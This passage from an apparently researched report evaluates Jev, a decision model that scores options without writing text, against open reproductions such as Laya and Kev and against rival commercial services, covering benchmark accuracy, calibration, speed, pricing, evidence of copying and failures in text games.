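| Response time | 32.8 to 39.5 ms, local GPU | 264 to 276 ms, over the internet |

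The calibration comparison favors Laya because only Laya's figure was adjusted. Its error fell to 0.081 after Mukkunnoth fitted a temperature for each question type. Before that, it was nearly twice Jev's unadjusted 0.246. Ollaya's website still uses the comparison of 0.081 with 0.246 as a selling point, although it does mention the fitting.

The speed comparison has a similar problem. Laya's 32.8 milliseconds is for the multilingual checkpoint on one Tesla T4, an older data-centre GPU, while the Jev requests crossed the Atlantic. The network therefore accounts for an unknown part of the sevenfold difference. Laya is still fast, and Ollaya's developers measured about 10 milliseconds for five questions on a better GPU.

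Laya lost by a wide margin on Banking77, even allowing for Jev being tested on a version with 72 labels instead of 77. Mukkunnoth attributes this to the fixed number of tokens that all the options in a question share. With 77 labels, each gets only three or four, which often isn't enough to tell two kinds of card problem apart. Unsloth's documentation gives the same reason for trimming labels once a question has more than about 20 described options.

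### Independent tests of Laya

In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to Jev 1.13.0, two of Laya's checkpoints and three sizes of Kev, another open model. They generated the texts with programs and derived each correct answer from a rule stated in the question, so no model could have seen the items in training.

In one item, a customer with an enterprise account can still log in but wants an email address changed, and demands that someone escalate the request "NOW". Under the rule, a request for action scores 1, anger adds 1 and an enterprise account adds 1, so the priority is 3. Laya's checkpoints got 34% to 38% of these priorities right, while always choosing the most common priority would have got 34% right. Jev did far better, although its accuracy varied by 24 points depending on how the researchers worded the rule.

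Other questions produced similar gaps. When asked which of five teams owned a problem recorded in a log, Jev was right every time, while the two Laya checkpoints were right 41% and 47% of the time. The Laya checkpoints also mostly ignored negation, giving much the same answer to a question and its opposite. When a text was too long, they cut it off without warning and still returned an answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested Mukkunnoth's explanation that Laya has trouble with long lists because the options get too few tokens. On questions that asked for the best passage in a list, both Laya checkpoints fell to nearly zero accuracy before the list reached 100 options, and giving the options more tokens didn't help. The token shortage may still matter on Banking77, but it can't be the whole explanation.

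The tests also showed that Laya came with an odd temperature setting of 0.10 for questions with 11 or more options, which multiplies every raw number by ten. An option that leads another by 0.3 should be about 1.35 times as likely, but this setting makes it 20 times as likely. The setting doesn't change which option ranks first, but it makes wrong answers look certain. If Mukkunnoth used it in his language test, where every question had 20 options, it would explain much of the confidence in Khmer.

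None of this means that small encoders are useless. DistilBERT, an older and smaller encoder, got every support-ticket and phishing question right after the researchers trained it on other items from the same programs. Those items follow templates, so they are easy to learn, but the result suggests that Laya's weakness lies in applying rules it hasn't seen before. A company with labelled examples could fine-tune it. (The tests used version 0.3.4 of Laya's software, and Mukkunnoth has since released at least 0.3.20.)

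Using Laya for easy questions and Jev for hard ones can improve accuracy without avoiding many calls to Jev. On phishing emails, giving Jev the third of questions on which Laya's English checkpoint was least certain closed half the accuracy gap between the two models. But those questions were spread over nearly all the emails, so almost every email would still have needed a call to Jev.

In *I stress-tested Laya, an open decision model, on pharma surveillance*, Ma (2026) tried Laya on tasks closer to a real company's work. Over a week of evenings, Ma used it to sort emails, screen multilingual reports about medicines already on sale, and classify real pharmaceutical documents in a smaller and a larger collection. Ma also fine-tuned the model, examined its calibration and deployed it on a cloud service. Seven published notebooks contain the data and redraw the figures, so others can check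 the results. None of the six scenarios compares Laya with Jev, so the test is more useful for deciding whether to use Laya than for judging which model is better.

### Models built on Qwen

Unlike most of the open reproductions, Laya uses an encoder. Most developers started from Qwen, a family of open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it to answer typed questions. *DecisionPivot* (2026) lists models including Bosun 3.1, with 1.7 billion parameters, and d3, with 27 billion, both based on Qwen. Several developers trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged, which reduces the computing power needed for training. Small design choices can limit which questions a model can answer. CoCo-Decision, for example, labels its options with the 26 letters of the alphabet, so it can't answer a question with more than 26 options.

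*this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) presents a model of about 2 billion parameters, adapted from an open decision model called decider-2b. The model can read the questions before the state, the reverse of the order that Hume inferred for Jev. A company that asks the same questions about many tickets can therefore process the questions once and reuse the result. With 500 tokens of questions and 1,000 tickets of 100 tokens each, this reduces the number of tokens processed from 600,000 to about 100,500.

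The paper reports 30.9 milliseconds per decision on a laptop GPU, and an accuracy of 0.941 against Jev's 0.765. Both accuracy figures come from 68 questions about positions on maps, of which the model answered 12 more correctly than Jev did. The developers of NanoJev, another reproduction, had sent these questions to Jev and published them with its replies. Cheng and colleagues also used NanoJev's simulator to produce some of their training material, so the questions probably resembled what their model was trained on.

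They then built a larger test of 7,305 questions about maps and mazes. Their model scored 0.409 at first, while always giving the same answer would have scored 0.343. After training on 60,200 new questions of the same kinds, it scored 0.839. On a subset that a third party also ran through Jev, it scored 0.844 and Jev scored 0.803. Jev had presumably not been trained on such questions, and Cheng and colleagues say this makes the comparison scientifically weak.

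In a further experiment, the model answered two questions about the length of the shortest path in each of 300 mazes: which of five ranges it fell into, and whether it was even or odd. The model had practised only the first question. When it got the range right, it answered the second question correctly 51.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Training had taught it to recognise mazes that look short or long without working out the distance.

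### SemIf and the effect of price on a ranking

Another Qwen-based model, SemIf, scored almost as high as Jev in an early ranking. By 20 September, within a week of Jev's launch, Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) had scored 21 systems on 534 decisions. The total score is the geometric mean of four parts, which is the fourth root of their product.

| Model | Total | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost |
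|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 75.4 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 |
| SemIf | 74.7 | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 |
| Laya | 70.1 | 63 | 62 | 71 | 86 |

Laya's total looks respectable mainly because it is cheap to run. Without cost, the geometric mean of the other three parts is about 85 for Jev, 81 for SemIf and 65 for Laya. The costs of SemIf and Laya are also estimates, while Jev's is a published price. SemIf's result is more impressive because it came close to Jev on everything except calibration, using an underlying model with only 4 billion parameters.

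### The Jev Decision Index

The best-known ranking of reproductions is the Jev Decision Index on Hugging Face. It is run by apolinário, a machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, according to PyTorchKR's *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), an overview on a Korean programming forum. On 5 October the index covered 70 models and 38 benchmarks. Jev was first with 57.91 points, and the nearest open model, Surogate Rune, had 57.44.

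The ranking was very different two weeks later. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an audit by a machine-run website, counted 173 reproductions besides Jev and put Jev 1.14 in 13th place with 61.53 points. Public benchmarks now made up only 20% of the full score, with 50% from private tests of the same skills and 30% from private tasks in new subject areas.

The audit is the only source for these weights and rankings, and it could recompute only the arithmetic. The maintainers run the private tests themselves, so outsiders have to trust them. But private tests make it harder to train a model on the test questions, which is a real risk when dozens of developers compete on the same public benchmarks. On the public benchmarks alone, Jev would rank 20th. Its higher place in the full ranking could mean that some open models had been tuned to the public questions, or that the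 private ones suit Jev.

The change since early October is also hard to read, because the scoring, the version of Jev and the number of competitors all changed. It would be a mistake to conclude that open models overtook Jev in a fortnight by exactly as much as the rankings suggest. (Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a separate Decision Index, with different tests and 45% of its weight on private data.)

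### What rapid reproduction proves

Developers rebuilt Jev's interface within days, using TypeSafe's documentation. Their speed shows that the interface is easy to build from a description, but it doesn't show that the interface was obvious beforehand.

Some open reproductions needed hardly any training. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open setups, several of which wrap an ordinary language model or read the scores it assigns to the option letters. According to PyTorchKR's account of the October index, Decider chat added only a decoding technique to Google's Gemma 4 31B and finished within 0.6 points of Jev. A team with Almeida's background could therefore have reached a similar product by starting from a large language model, without drawing on SalesRLAgent.

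Only tests on the same questions can show whether the copies are as good as Jev. Yang and colleagues gave the models logs in which people join and leave projects, and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. When the answer depended on two or more changes, in logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Jev was right 84% of the time, OpenJev-27B 95% and Decider-4B 67%.

Jev did better on real tasks that seemed to need reasoning, answering 74% correctly, against 62% to 70% for the open models with 27 billion parameters. But there were only 92 questions, so the best open model was about four answers behind. The researchers had also picked these questions partly because Qwen3.8-27B got them wrong when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Since most of the open models use Qwen, this probably lowered their scores.

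Sharma and colleagues' results for Kev are mixed as well. The 9-billion-parameter version matched Jev at finding the right team in a log, and beat it at rating how serious a policy violation was, with 86% against Jev's 75%. It scored only 53% to 60% at judging the priority of translated support tickets, depending on the language, while Jev scored 92% to 99%.

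## The commercial decision models released after Jev

Large companies followed the independent developers within weeks. OpenAI announced a decision service at its developer conference on 29 September, fifteen days after Jev's launch, and was running a public beta by 6 October. Microsoft released a decision model on 9 October. Three days later Ferreira wrote that such models were flooding the market, and IT之家's summary of that article also names Fastino's Glide, Cloudflare's Clef and Perplexity's Decider. Liquid AI, a developer of small models, was selling a decision model called d1 in October. Microsoft and Liquid AI both released new versions in November.

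| Model | Available from | Input | Types of answer | Price per million input tokens | Built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 14 September | Text, later images | Choice, score, noul, later box | $0.042 | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI Decisions API | By 6 October (beta), 22 October (full release) | Text, images | Choice, score, predicate | $0.10, or $0.01 for cached text | GPT-6 Luna |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 9 October | Text | Multiple choice, rating, yes/no | $0.042 | Qwen3.5-9B |
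| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | 18 November | Text, images | The same, plus every option that applies | $0.042 to $0.050 | Gemma 4 26B A4 |
| d1.2 | 16 November | Text, images, audio | Fixed outcomes, values, passages, boxes | $0.02 | A Liquid AI model |
| d1.2-ultra | 16 November | Text, images, audio | As d1.2 | $0.042 | A Liquid AI model |

None of these services charges for output. Sorting a million support tickets of 500 tokens each would cost about $10 with d1.2, $21 with Jev and $50 with OpenAI. A difference of $40 probably won't determine which supplier a company with that many tickets chooses.

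### OpenAI's Decisions API

Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, calls OpenAI's service "Jev-style" and finds the two interfaces very similar in concept. OpenAI's predicate is the same as TypeSafe's noul. Willison already had a plugin for sending questions to Jev, so he had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, read the documentation for OpenAI's service and write a similar plugin for it. OpenAI's service also accepts images, whereas Jev accepted only text at the time. When Willison asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, the service returned a probability of 0.0.

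OpenAI made the service generally available on 22 October. Since the beta, it has added a connection to GPT-Live for voice applications and the option to process requests in the US or the EU, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). It has also doubled the limit on questions per request to 400.

The list price is more than double Jev's, but it falls steeply when a customer sends the same text again. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布全面开放决策 API*, gives $0.10 per million tokens for new input and $0.01 for input that OpenAI has cached. If a share *s* of the input is cached, the average price is

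$$0.10(1-s) + 0.01s = 0.10 - 0.09s$$

which drops below Jev's $0.042 once *s* exceeds about 64%. Suppose a company sends a 10,000-token policy manual with every 500-token ticket. With the manual cached, each request costs $0.00015 at OpenAI, against $0.00044 at Jev's flat rate. For short tickets with nothing to reuse, Jev is cheaper.

### Microsoft's two models

Microsoft built its first decision model the way most independent developers built theirs. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) explains that the company further trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B to score a fixed set of options in a single pass. Besides answering the usual question types, the model can grade another model's response or an agent's actions against a rubric.

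Microsoft tested it on 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions and reported the highest accuracy of any model in the comparison. Jaloza writes that it was 4.5 times as fast as the runner-up, Quyet-1.0-Large, while Smith gives 2.5 times and names the runner-up as H2O-Lightning-4B. One model may have come second on accuracy and the other on speed.

According to 鲍, in *速度是GPT-6 Sol的35倍！微软推出高速决策AI模型，36项测试准确率第一*, Microsoft's Xbox research team also used the model to classify more than 10,000 pieces of feedback on games. The team found the quality similar to that of GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, at about a 200th of the cost. Microsoft also altered the same requests in eight ways to see whether the model's decisions changed. On average, 1.3% of decisions did, and none changed when the testers reversed the order of the options.

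That last figure looks better than Munot's results for Jev, d1 and OpenAI's service, which all favoured certain positions in a list, but the tests differ a lot. In Munot's lists of identical options, a model could choose only by position. On lists with one correct tool, moving it from first to tenth place changed the accuracy of Jev and d1 by at most 4 percentage points. Microsoft's model might well do badly with identical options too.

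Smith and Jaloza both report that Microsoft planned to move the model to its own MAI models and to OpenAI's. Microsoft (2026) explains that the next version, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, instead uses Google's Gemma 4 26B A4. By the usual naming convention, this is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters on each token. Microsoft reports that version 1.1 is more than twice as fast as its predecessor, which used all 9 billion of its parameters on every token. The smaller number of active parameters could explain much of the speedup, although Microsoft also wrote its own software for running the model. Microsoft evidently shares Hume's view that this design suits decision models, but its choice is not evidence about Jev.

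For version 1.1, Microsoft raised the number of benchmarks to 102, with more than 385,000 questions, and reported an average accuracy of 78.8%. The update also added image input and regional pricing. Processing within the EU or the Asia-Pacific region costs $0.050 per million tokens, 19% more than the global rate. Companies with legal limits on where their data can go will probably pay the higher rate.

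Microsoft has a distribution advantage over TypeSafe. On 17 November it added yes/no, choice and score questions to Azure Logic Apps, a service that many companies use to connect their business software. Customers don't have to deploy a model themselves, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (2026). An employee who has never heard of Jev could add a question about incoming invoices to an existing workflow.

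### From d1 to d1.2

Liquid AI has gone furthest beyond Jev's original question types. Its *d1.2* (2026) presents five new tasks and two hosted models, d1.2 for cheap, fast work and d1.2-ultra for harder decisions. A developer can ask how much is due on an invoice and get the value and the characters it came from. The model can also mark every piece of personal data in a note, or draw a rectangle around the signature on a scanned form.

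A decision model, which writes no text, can still do these tasks. To extract an amount, it can give every position in the document a probability of being the start or the end of the answer. The program then copies out the characters in between. BERT models answered reading-comprehension questions this way in 2018, so extracting values, like classifying tickets, was not a new invention. Liquid AI may use some other method.

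For several of these tasks, the model can return "not found". Jev's choice questions allow for that only if the caller includes an "other" option. *d1.2-ultra*, from the software directory TrustList, also describes a question type that gives each applicable option its own probability. This suits a ticket that concerns both billing and account access, because the two probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

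Liquid AI's *d1-2B* is smaller than the company's hosted models and, unlike them, can run on a customer's own computers. It has 2 billion parameters, handles text and images, and comes under Liquid AI's own licence.

### Clef, Decider and Glide

Much less information is available about the other three products in Ferreira's report. IT之家 notes that Clef and Decider have open weights, so customers can run them on their own hardware, and names Glide without describing it. The summary gives no price, launch date or underlying model for any of the three, though all were out by 12 October.

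Cloudflare protects websites from attacks and speeds them up, and Perplexity runs an AI search engine. Both make enormous numbers of small judgements, such as whether a visitor is a bot or whether a page answers a query. They may have wanted a decision model for their own use anyway, and if so, they would lose little by giving the weights away. This is a guess, as this report has no record of either company's reasons.

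### Which of them are new models?

A company can offer a decision service without training anything. It can read an existing language model's probabilities for the option letters, as in the MMLU tests, and offer the results through a new API endpoint.

Microsoft clearly did more than that, since it describes further training of both Qwen and Gemma. Liquid AI very likely trained d1-2B for decisions and calibration, since it published the model as separate weights labelled for those uses. The architecture comes from Liquid AI's own family of image-and-text models. Buyers of Clef and Decider can at least inspect what they are running.

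It is unclear whether OpenAI retrained Luna for its API. The company says that it built the API "with GPT-6 Luna" and that the service focuses Luna's intelligence on questions with bounded answers. This could describe either a retrained Luna or an unchanged one with text generation switched off. OpenAI advertises up to ten times the speed of Luna through its ordinary interface, but this doesn't settle the question, because much of the gain could come from skipping the text.

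Munot noticed that OpenAI's service sometimes refuses a question and returns no probabilities, whereas Jev and d1 answered every question in the same tests. Chat models learn to refuse in safety training, so the refusals may mean that Luna's chat training still affects the service. But OpenAI could also have put a separate safety filter in front of the model. Which explanation is right matters to customers because chat training tends to damage calibration.

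Munot's tests show that the products aren't all the same model. Given five identical copies of a tool, d1 and OpenAI's service each picked the first copy 98% of the time, while Jev picked it 36% of the time. If either company were quietly reselling Jev, its product's answers should have been much closer to Jev's.

### How many people use them

Constantin (2026), in *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word*, reports the widely repeated figure that Jev reached 13% of Vercel's paid teams within 24 hours of its launch. Vercel hosts websites and runs a gateway that lets customers call models from many companies. Constantin calls this the fastest adoption in the gateway's history, though the headline limits the record to this year.

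The figure is impressive, but it measures interest in Jev better than use of it. A team that sent Jev a single test question presumably counts the same as one that moved its whole support desk to it. Constantin doesn't give the number of teams, or make clear whether the 13% refers to all paying customers or only to those who use the gateway. TypeSafe also had a waiting list for direct access, and developers who didn't want to wait could go through a reseller, which would have raised Vercel's share. Vercel earns money from the gateway, so it has a reason to advertise a success.

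The other figure is Botmonster Tech's count of more than 3,000 GitHub repositories exploring Jev in five days. GitHub is the main site where programmers share code. Anyone can start a repository there for free, and it can hold a finished product, an abandoned experiment or nothing at all. AI has also made such projects very quick to produce, as Willison's plugin illustrates, so a count like this means considerably less than it would have in 2022, when people had to write the code themselves.

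Botmonster Tech gives more weight to the resellers' response. Jev's requests don't fit the OpenAI format that most AI services copy, so Vercel and OpenRouter, another reseller, each built a new kind of connection for it within a week. Companies don't usually spend engineers' time on a product they expect to disappear.

The evidence for the later products is mostly customer statements that the sellers selected. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes one from the document storage company Box. In a test of 30 cases, Box found OpenAI's service about five times faster than the ordinary interface at deciding where to send insurance certificates, with the same accuracy. A system that misdirects one certificate in twenty would still get all 30 right about a fifth of the time, so the accuracy is largely untested, though the speed claim is believable. Xbox's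 trial, on 10,000 pieces of feedback, is more serious, but Xbox belongs to the company selling the model.

None of these figures measures how many decisions customers pay for each month or how many of the first week's users came back. Those two numbers could settle much of the argument about whether Jev is a fad.

### Why so many appeared within weeks

According to the summary in Ferreira's article, TypeSafe allegedly copied a researcher's architecture "but got copied itself". The second claim is far easier to support than the first.

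The price is the best evidence of copying. TypeSafe charged $0.042 per million tokens from the start, and Microsoft then chose the same price for a model with 9 billion parameters. Microsoft kept that global rate when it moved to a quite different network with 26 billion. Liquid AI also charged $0.042 for d1.2-ultra. Models this different don't cost the same to run, to a tenth of a cent, so Microsoft and Liquid AI almost certainly took the number from TypeSafe's price list.

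The later models show other traces of Jev. Microsoft measured its model's response time on a test set called JevBench, according to 鲍. Liquid AI tagged d1-2B with "system-one", TypeSafe's name for the category. OpenAI and Microsoft both offer TypeSafe's three question types, though neither adopted the word "noul".

None of these companies is known to have acknowledged Mukkunnoth. Jaloza introduces decision models as a "quickly emerging" category without mentioning where the category came from.

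The products resemble Jev because the companies imitated it, and they could arrive so fast because everything needed to turn a language model into a decision model was already public before Jev. Independent developers had working versions within days, and a company with its own computers and engineers could easily do the same in three or four weeks. Microsoft also seems to have built its product in a hurry, since it started from a Chinese competitor's open model while already planning to replace that model with its own.

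The companies may also have developed their models independently, but there is little evidence that they did. OpenAI has the strongest case, because fifteen days is a short time for a large company to notice a competitor, agree on a response and announce it on stage. However, OpenAI owned Luna and could read its probabilities at any time, and its engineers had another week between the announcement and the beta. No company has presented a design or prototype dated before 14 September, though one may exist.

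Large companies therefore most likely learned from Jev that developers wanted this kind of product, and then built it from known parts. Microsoft and Liquid AI did more than repackage those parts, since they trained their models and added abilities that Jev lacked at launch.

These releases have some bearing on the dispute with Mukkunnoth. SalesRLAgent had been public for almost eighteen months without prompting similar releases, while Jev prompted them in four weeks, so the companies were responding to Jev. This doesn't show who had the underlying idea first. But the identical price is the kind of arbitrary shared detail that counts as evidence of copying, and nobody has found such a detail linking Jev to SalesRLAgent.

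### How TypeSafe responded

TypeSafe doesn't appear to have cut Jev's price, which was still $0.042 when Smith compared it with Microsoft's model on 13 October. Low prices were part of the plan from the beginning. Jev is named after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who argued that people use more of a resource as it becomes cheaper to use. TypeSafe is betting that programs will request far more decisions if each costs almost nothing. But customers can make those extra decisions with another company's model, and d1.2 has cost less than half as much as Jev since November.

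The company did add experimental image input and the box question in version 1.14. Its post about that version is undated, but Willison described Jev as text-only on 6 October, and an audit about two weeks after 5 October already listed version 1.14 in an independent ranking. Jev's image support therefore probably became public within two weeks of OpenAI's. If the previous version could already process images, as TypeSafe says, competition may have determined when the feature was released. A month later Liquid AI offered its own box question under the same name, so by then copying features had become routine.

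TypeSafe also had money to respond with. It announced its $870 million round on 9 October, the day Microsoft released a rival at the same price. OpenAI had said on stage ten days earlier that it was entering the market too, so the investors must have known. They evidently thought TypeSafe could stay ahead, or at least that the market would have room for several suppliers.

TypeSafe has not published a technical paper on the methods that Almeida announced at launch. Microsoft, by contrast, names the open model behind each of its versions, and Liquid AI lets anyone download one of its own models. TypeSafe's secrecy made more sense when Jev had no competitors. Now it mainly prevents the company from showing that its method is better than ordinary training on an open model, which a customer comparing two services priced at $0.042 would want to know.

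Constantin reports that TypeSafe trains Jev entirely on synthetic data that it generates itself. If that is accurate, Jev wasn't trained on Mukkunnoth's published sales conversations, but TypeSafe has released nothing that would let an outsider check.

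## Measured accuracy, speed and cost

In TypeSafe's launch post for Jev, Almeida wrote that it matches existing language models on System One tasks while being "two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient". In his comparison table, he lists response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev and 3 to 329 seconds for frontier models, and claims that Jev can be 40 to 200 times faster at the same level of intelligence. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and its output is free. Almeida puts language models at $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens and about five times as much for output.

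### Which models and which tasks?

The table doesn't name the language models or tasks behind the figure of 40 to 200. It links to a separate benchmarking site for the 3 to 329 seconds, while TypeSafe mostly tested Jev from its own laptops on the US West Coast, near its servers, so the two ranges of times may not describe the same requests. Dividing the language models' times by Jev's gives ratios from 6 (3 seconds against 0.5) to 4,700 (329 seconds against 0.07). A model that takes five minutes is presumably reasoning through a hard problem, and people wouldn't use it that way to sort a support ticket.

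The more exact figures reported for Jev, 193 times faster and 445 times cheaper, have the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives TypeSafe's figures as about 200 times faster and 400 times cheaper than "equivalent LLM-based decisions", but doesn't say which language model counts as equivalent.

That choice can greatly change the answer. The request about the coding agent's forced push, which Jevals recorded on 21 September, had four questions and 434 input tokens. Suppose a language model reads the same 434 tokens and writes 75 tokens in reply, enough for four brief answers. The table shows the cost of this at the two ends of Almeida's range.

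| Model | Reading 434 tokens | Writing 75 tokens | Total | Multiple of Jev's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, $0.042 per million | $0.000018 | free | $0.000018 | 1 |
| Language model at $0.20 in, $1 out | $0.000087 | $0.000075 | $0.000162 | 9 |
| Language model at $10 in, $50 out | $0.00434 | $0.00375 | $0.00809 | 444 |

So it is believable that Jev is 445 times cheaper than the most expensive models. For the same request, it is about nine times cheaper than the cheapest. A million such requests would cost $18 with Jev, $162 with the cheap language model and $8,090 with the expensive one.

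### Why the advantage shrinks against small models

Jevals compared Jev with six language models and found much smaller differences in speed than TypeSafe claims. Jev's median response time was 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, depending on the set of tasks, while the language models' medians ranged from 0.53 to 2.21 seconds. Jev was therefore at most about five times as fast, and may have been only about 10% faster than the fastest language model. On the ticket about bounced payouts, Jev took 0.45 seconds and Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38.

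A thousand decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the language models. The cheapest language model therefore cost less than Jev on at least some of the tasks.

The response time of a language model has roughly three parts:

$$t = t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{reading}} + n \times t_{\text{token}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens the model writes. A decision model removes only the last part, the time spent writing them. Suppose the network takes 0.2 seconds, reading the prompt takes 0.1, and each written token takes 0.01. A language model that reasons for 1,000 tokens before answering takes 10.3 seconds, 34 times as long as the decision model's 0.3. If it answers in five tokens, it takes 0.35 seconds, only 17% longer. A small language model can also read and write faster than a large one, which may eliminate the difference.

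The same thing happens with cost, because the input makes up most of the bill when answers are short. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, priced the open decision model Kev-4B at Jev's rate. A thousand judgments cost $0.04 to $0.09 with Kev and $0.07 to $0.29 with Haiku 5.5, a small language model from Anthropic. Haiku was more accurate on all five tests that asked for the best of two or four answers. On JudgeBench, for example, it scored 69.9% and Kev scored 63.3%.

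When the researchers gave Kev a checklist that a language model had written for each question, Kev beat Haiku on one test, 81.1% to 73.9%, but the checklist raised Kev's cost to about that of Haiku. None of these results measure Jev's own accuracy. They do show that the savings are small, since a company making 100,000 such judgments a month would save perhaps $20 by choosing the decision model.

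### Thirty-seven public datasets

Deußer and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of Jev's accuracy. They sent Jev 1.13.0 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets. The tasks include sorting film reviews, routing bank customers' questions, moderating content, reading legal clauses and rating text on a scale. The datasets cover more than 200 language varieties. For each dataset, the researchers wrote one request template, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged. They gave Jev no worked examples.

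Two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Google's smaller Gemma-4-E4B, got the same requests with reasoning switched off. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets, lower on 9 and the same on one. The two models' margins of error didn't overlap on 11 of the 27 datasets where Jev led, but they overlapped on all 9 where Qwen led. Jev scored higher than Gemma on all 37.

| Task | Dataset | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
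|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | IMDB | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Which of 6 emotions does a message express? | Emotion | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |
| Which of 77 things does a bank customer want? | Banking77 | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Does one passage imply another? | ANLI | 73.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Questions about a passage, 122 language varieties | Belebele | 86.7% | 77.8% | 68.4% |
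| Exam questions in many subjects | MMLU | 91.8% | 81.7% | 67.4% |
| Whom or what does a pronoun refer to? | WinoGrande | 91.4% | 76.3% | 61.6% |
| Is a statement toxic? | ToxiGen | 87.8% | 83.2% | 80.6% |
| Is a prompt trying to hijack an AI? | Prompt Injections | 74.1% | 76.7% | 66.4% |

Jev does best when the answer depends on the gist of a short text in a widely spoken language, and is much weaker in rare languages. On Belebele, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, its accuracy was 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. When assigning sentences to one of seven topics, it got 19.6% right in Santali, not far above the 14% expected from guessing.

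Legal judgment was harder still, and Jev got an F1 score of 0.20 when asked whether clauses in German consumer contracts were void. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the void clauses and rarely flags valid ones. Qwen scored 0 because it never called a clause void, so the task may need more legal knowledge than any of these models can apply in one step. When tested on detecting attempts to hijack an AI, Jev raised no false alarms but missed half the attacks.

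Jev's scores for how similar two sentences are had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, but its scores for how helpful a chatbot's reply is had a correlation of only 0.40. Qwen did slightly better than Jev on 9 of the 12 rating scales.

The main run cost $9.15, and responses took 0.36 seconds on average. Asking more questions in the same request added little to the cost. A request that asked about 28 emotions used 765 tokens on average, compared with 559 for an ordinary classification request with one question.

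These results also show how much a score depends on who runs the test. In the comparison that Mukkunnoth published for Laya, Jev's accuracy is about 10 points lower on Emotion and 7 points higher on Banking77 than it is here. Differences in question wording, examples and labels could explain the gaps. Laya's 59.5% on Emotion looks clearly better than Jev's score in Mukkunnoth's comparison, but about equal to Jev's score here.

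### Had Jev seen the exam questions?

Jev scored higher on the calculation-heavy subjects of MMLU than on the others, 94.3% against 91.3%, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses. It scored 99% in college physics. Qwen and Gemma both scored lower on the calculation-heavy subjects, as expected of models that answer without working anything out. Jev also scored lower on such subjects on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark.

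MMLU has been public since 2020, so Deußer and colleagues suspected that its questions were in Jev's training data. They first moved every answer to a different letter. If Jev had memorised the answer letters, its accuracy would have dropped, but it stayed at 94.3%. Next they showed Jev only the subject and the options, without the question, to check whether it recognised the sets of answers. Its accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above chance.

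Neither test can detect a model that has memorised questions together with the text of their answers. Deußer and colleagues think exposure to the questions is the most plausible explanation, and suggest changing the numbers in the problems to test this.

Nobody seems to have done that with MMLU, but in *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote new calculation problems and gave them to Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. In one set, the model had to divide two numbers and pick the nearest whole number from 0 to 100. Jev was exactly right 44% of the time and within one of the answer 97% of the time. Qwen, without reasoning, scored 53% and 99%. On problems about the side of a square or the radius of a circle, Jev scored 39% and Qwen 45%.

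Jev did somewhat worse than Qwen on the new problems, although it had beaten Qwen by 20 points on MMLU's calculation-heavy questions. The two sets of problems differ, because a rough estimate is often enough to choose among four exam answers. But Qwen's rough estimates were also better than Jev's, which makes it more likely that MMLU questions were in Jev's training data. If so, Jev's scores on other old English benchmarks are also doubtful.

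### One decision after another

Deußer and colleagues also had Jev play five text-based games, in which it chose one permitted action at a time. In ALFWorld, where a player does household jobs such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, Jev completed 35% of 134 tasks. Qwen completed 54.5%, Gemma 6.7% and a hand-written program 90%. In TextWorld, which involves finding objects and following recipes, Jev completed 42% of 90 games and Qwen 51%, but the difference could be chance because there were so few games.

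Jev failed mostly by repeating actions. Nearly 45% of its ALFWorld steps repeated one of the previous two steps and got the same result. In 21 games it took the same useless action at least ten times in a row, even though every request included the full history. In BabyAI-Text, where the player moves around a grid, it completed 21% of the missions and often walked into the same wall repeatedly.

Jev did well at blackjack, where all the relevant information is visible, choosing the best move 90% of the time. On FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice with holes in it, it reached the goal in 13% of attempts, against 75% for the best strategy. It moved towards the goal in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions, though in about half of them moving away would have been safer. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers described where each move could land. They conclude that ordinary code should keep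 track of what an agent has already tried, and that Jev should choose among options whose consequences are stated explicitly.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) looked for the cause of Jev's wrong actions by asking it factual questions about a situation as well as which action to take. In 73% of the cases where Jev chose a wrong action, it had answered every factual question correctly. In ALFWorld, adding facts to the request raised its accuracy by at most 5 points, but stating the next subgoal raised it by 16. So Jev's wrong actions come mostly from failing to work out the next step rather than from misreading the situation.

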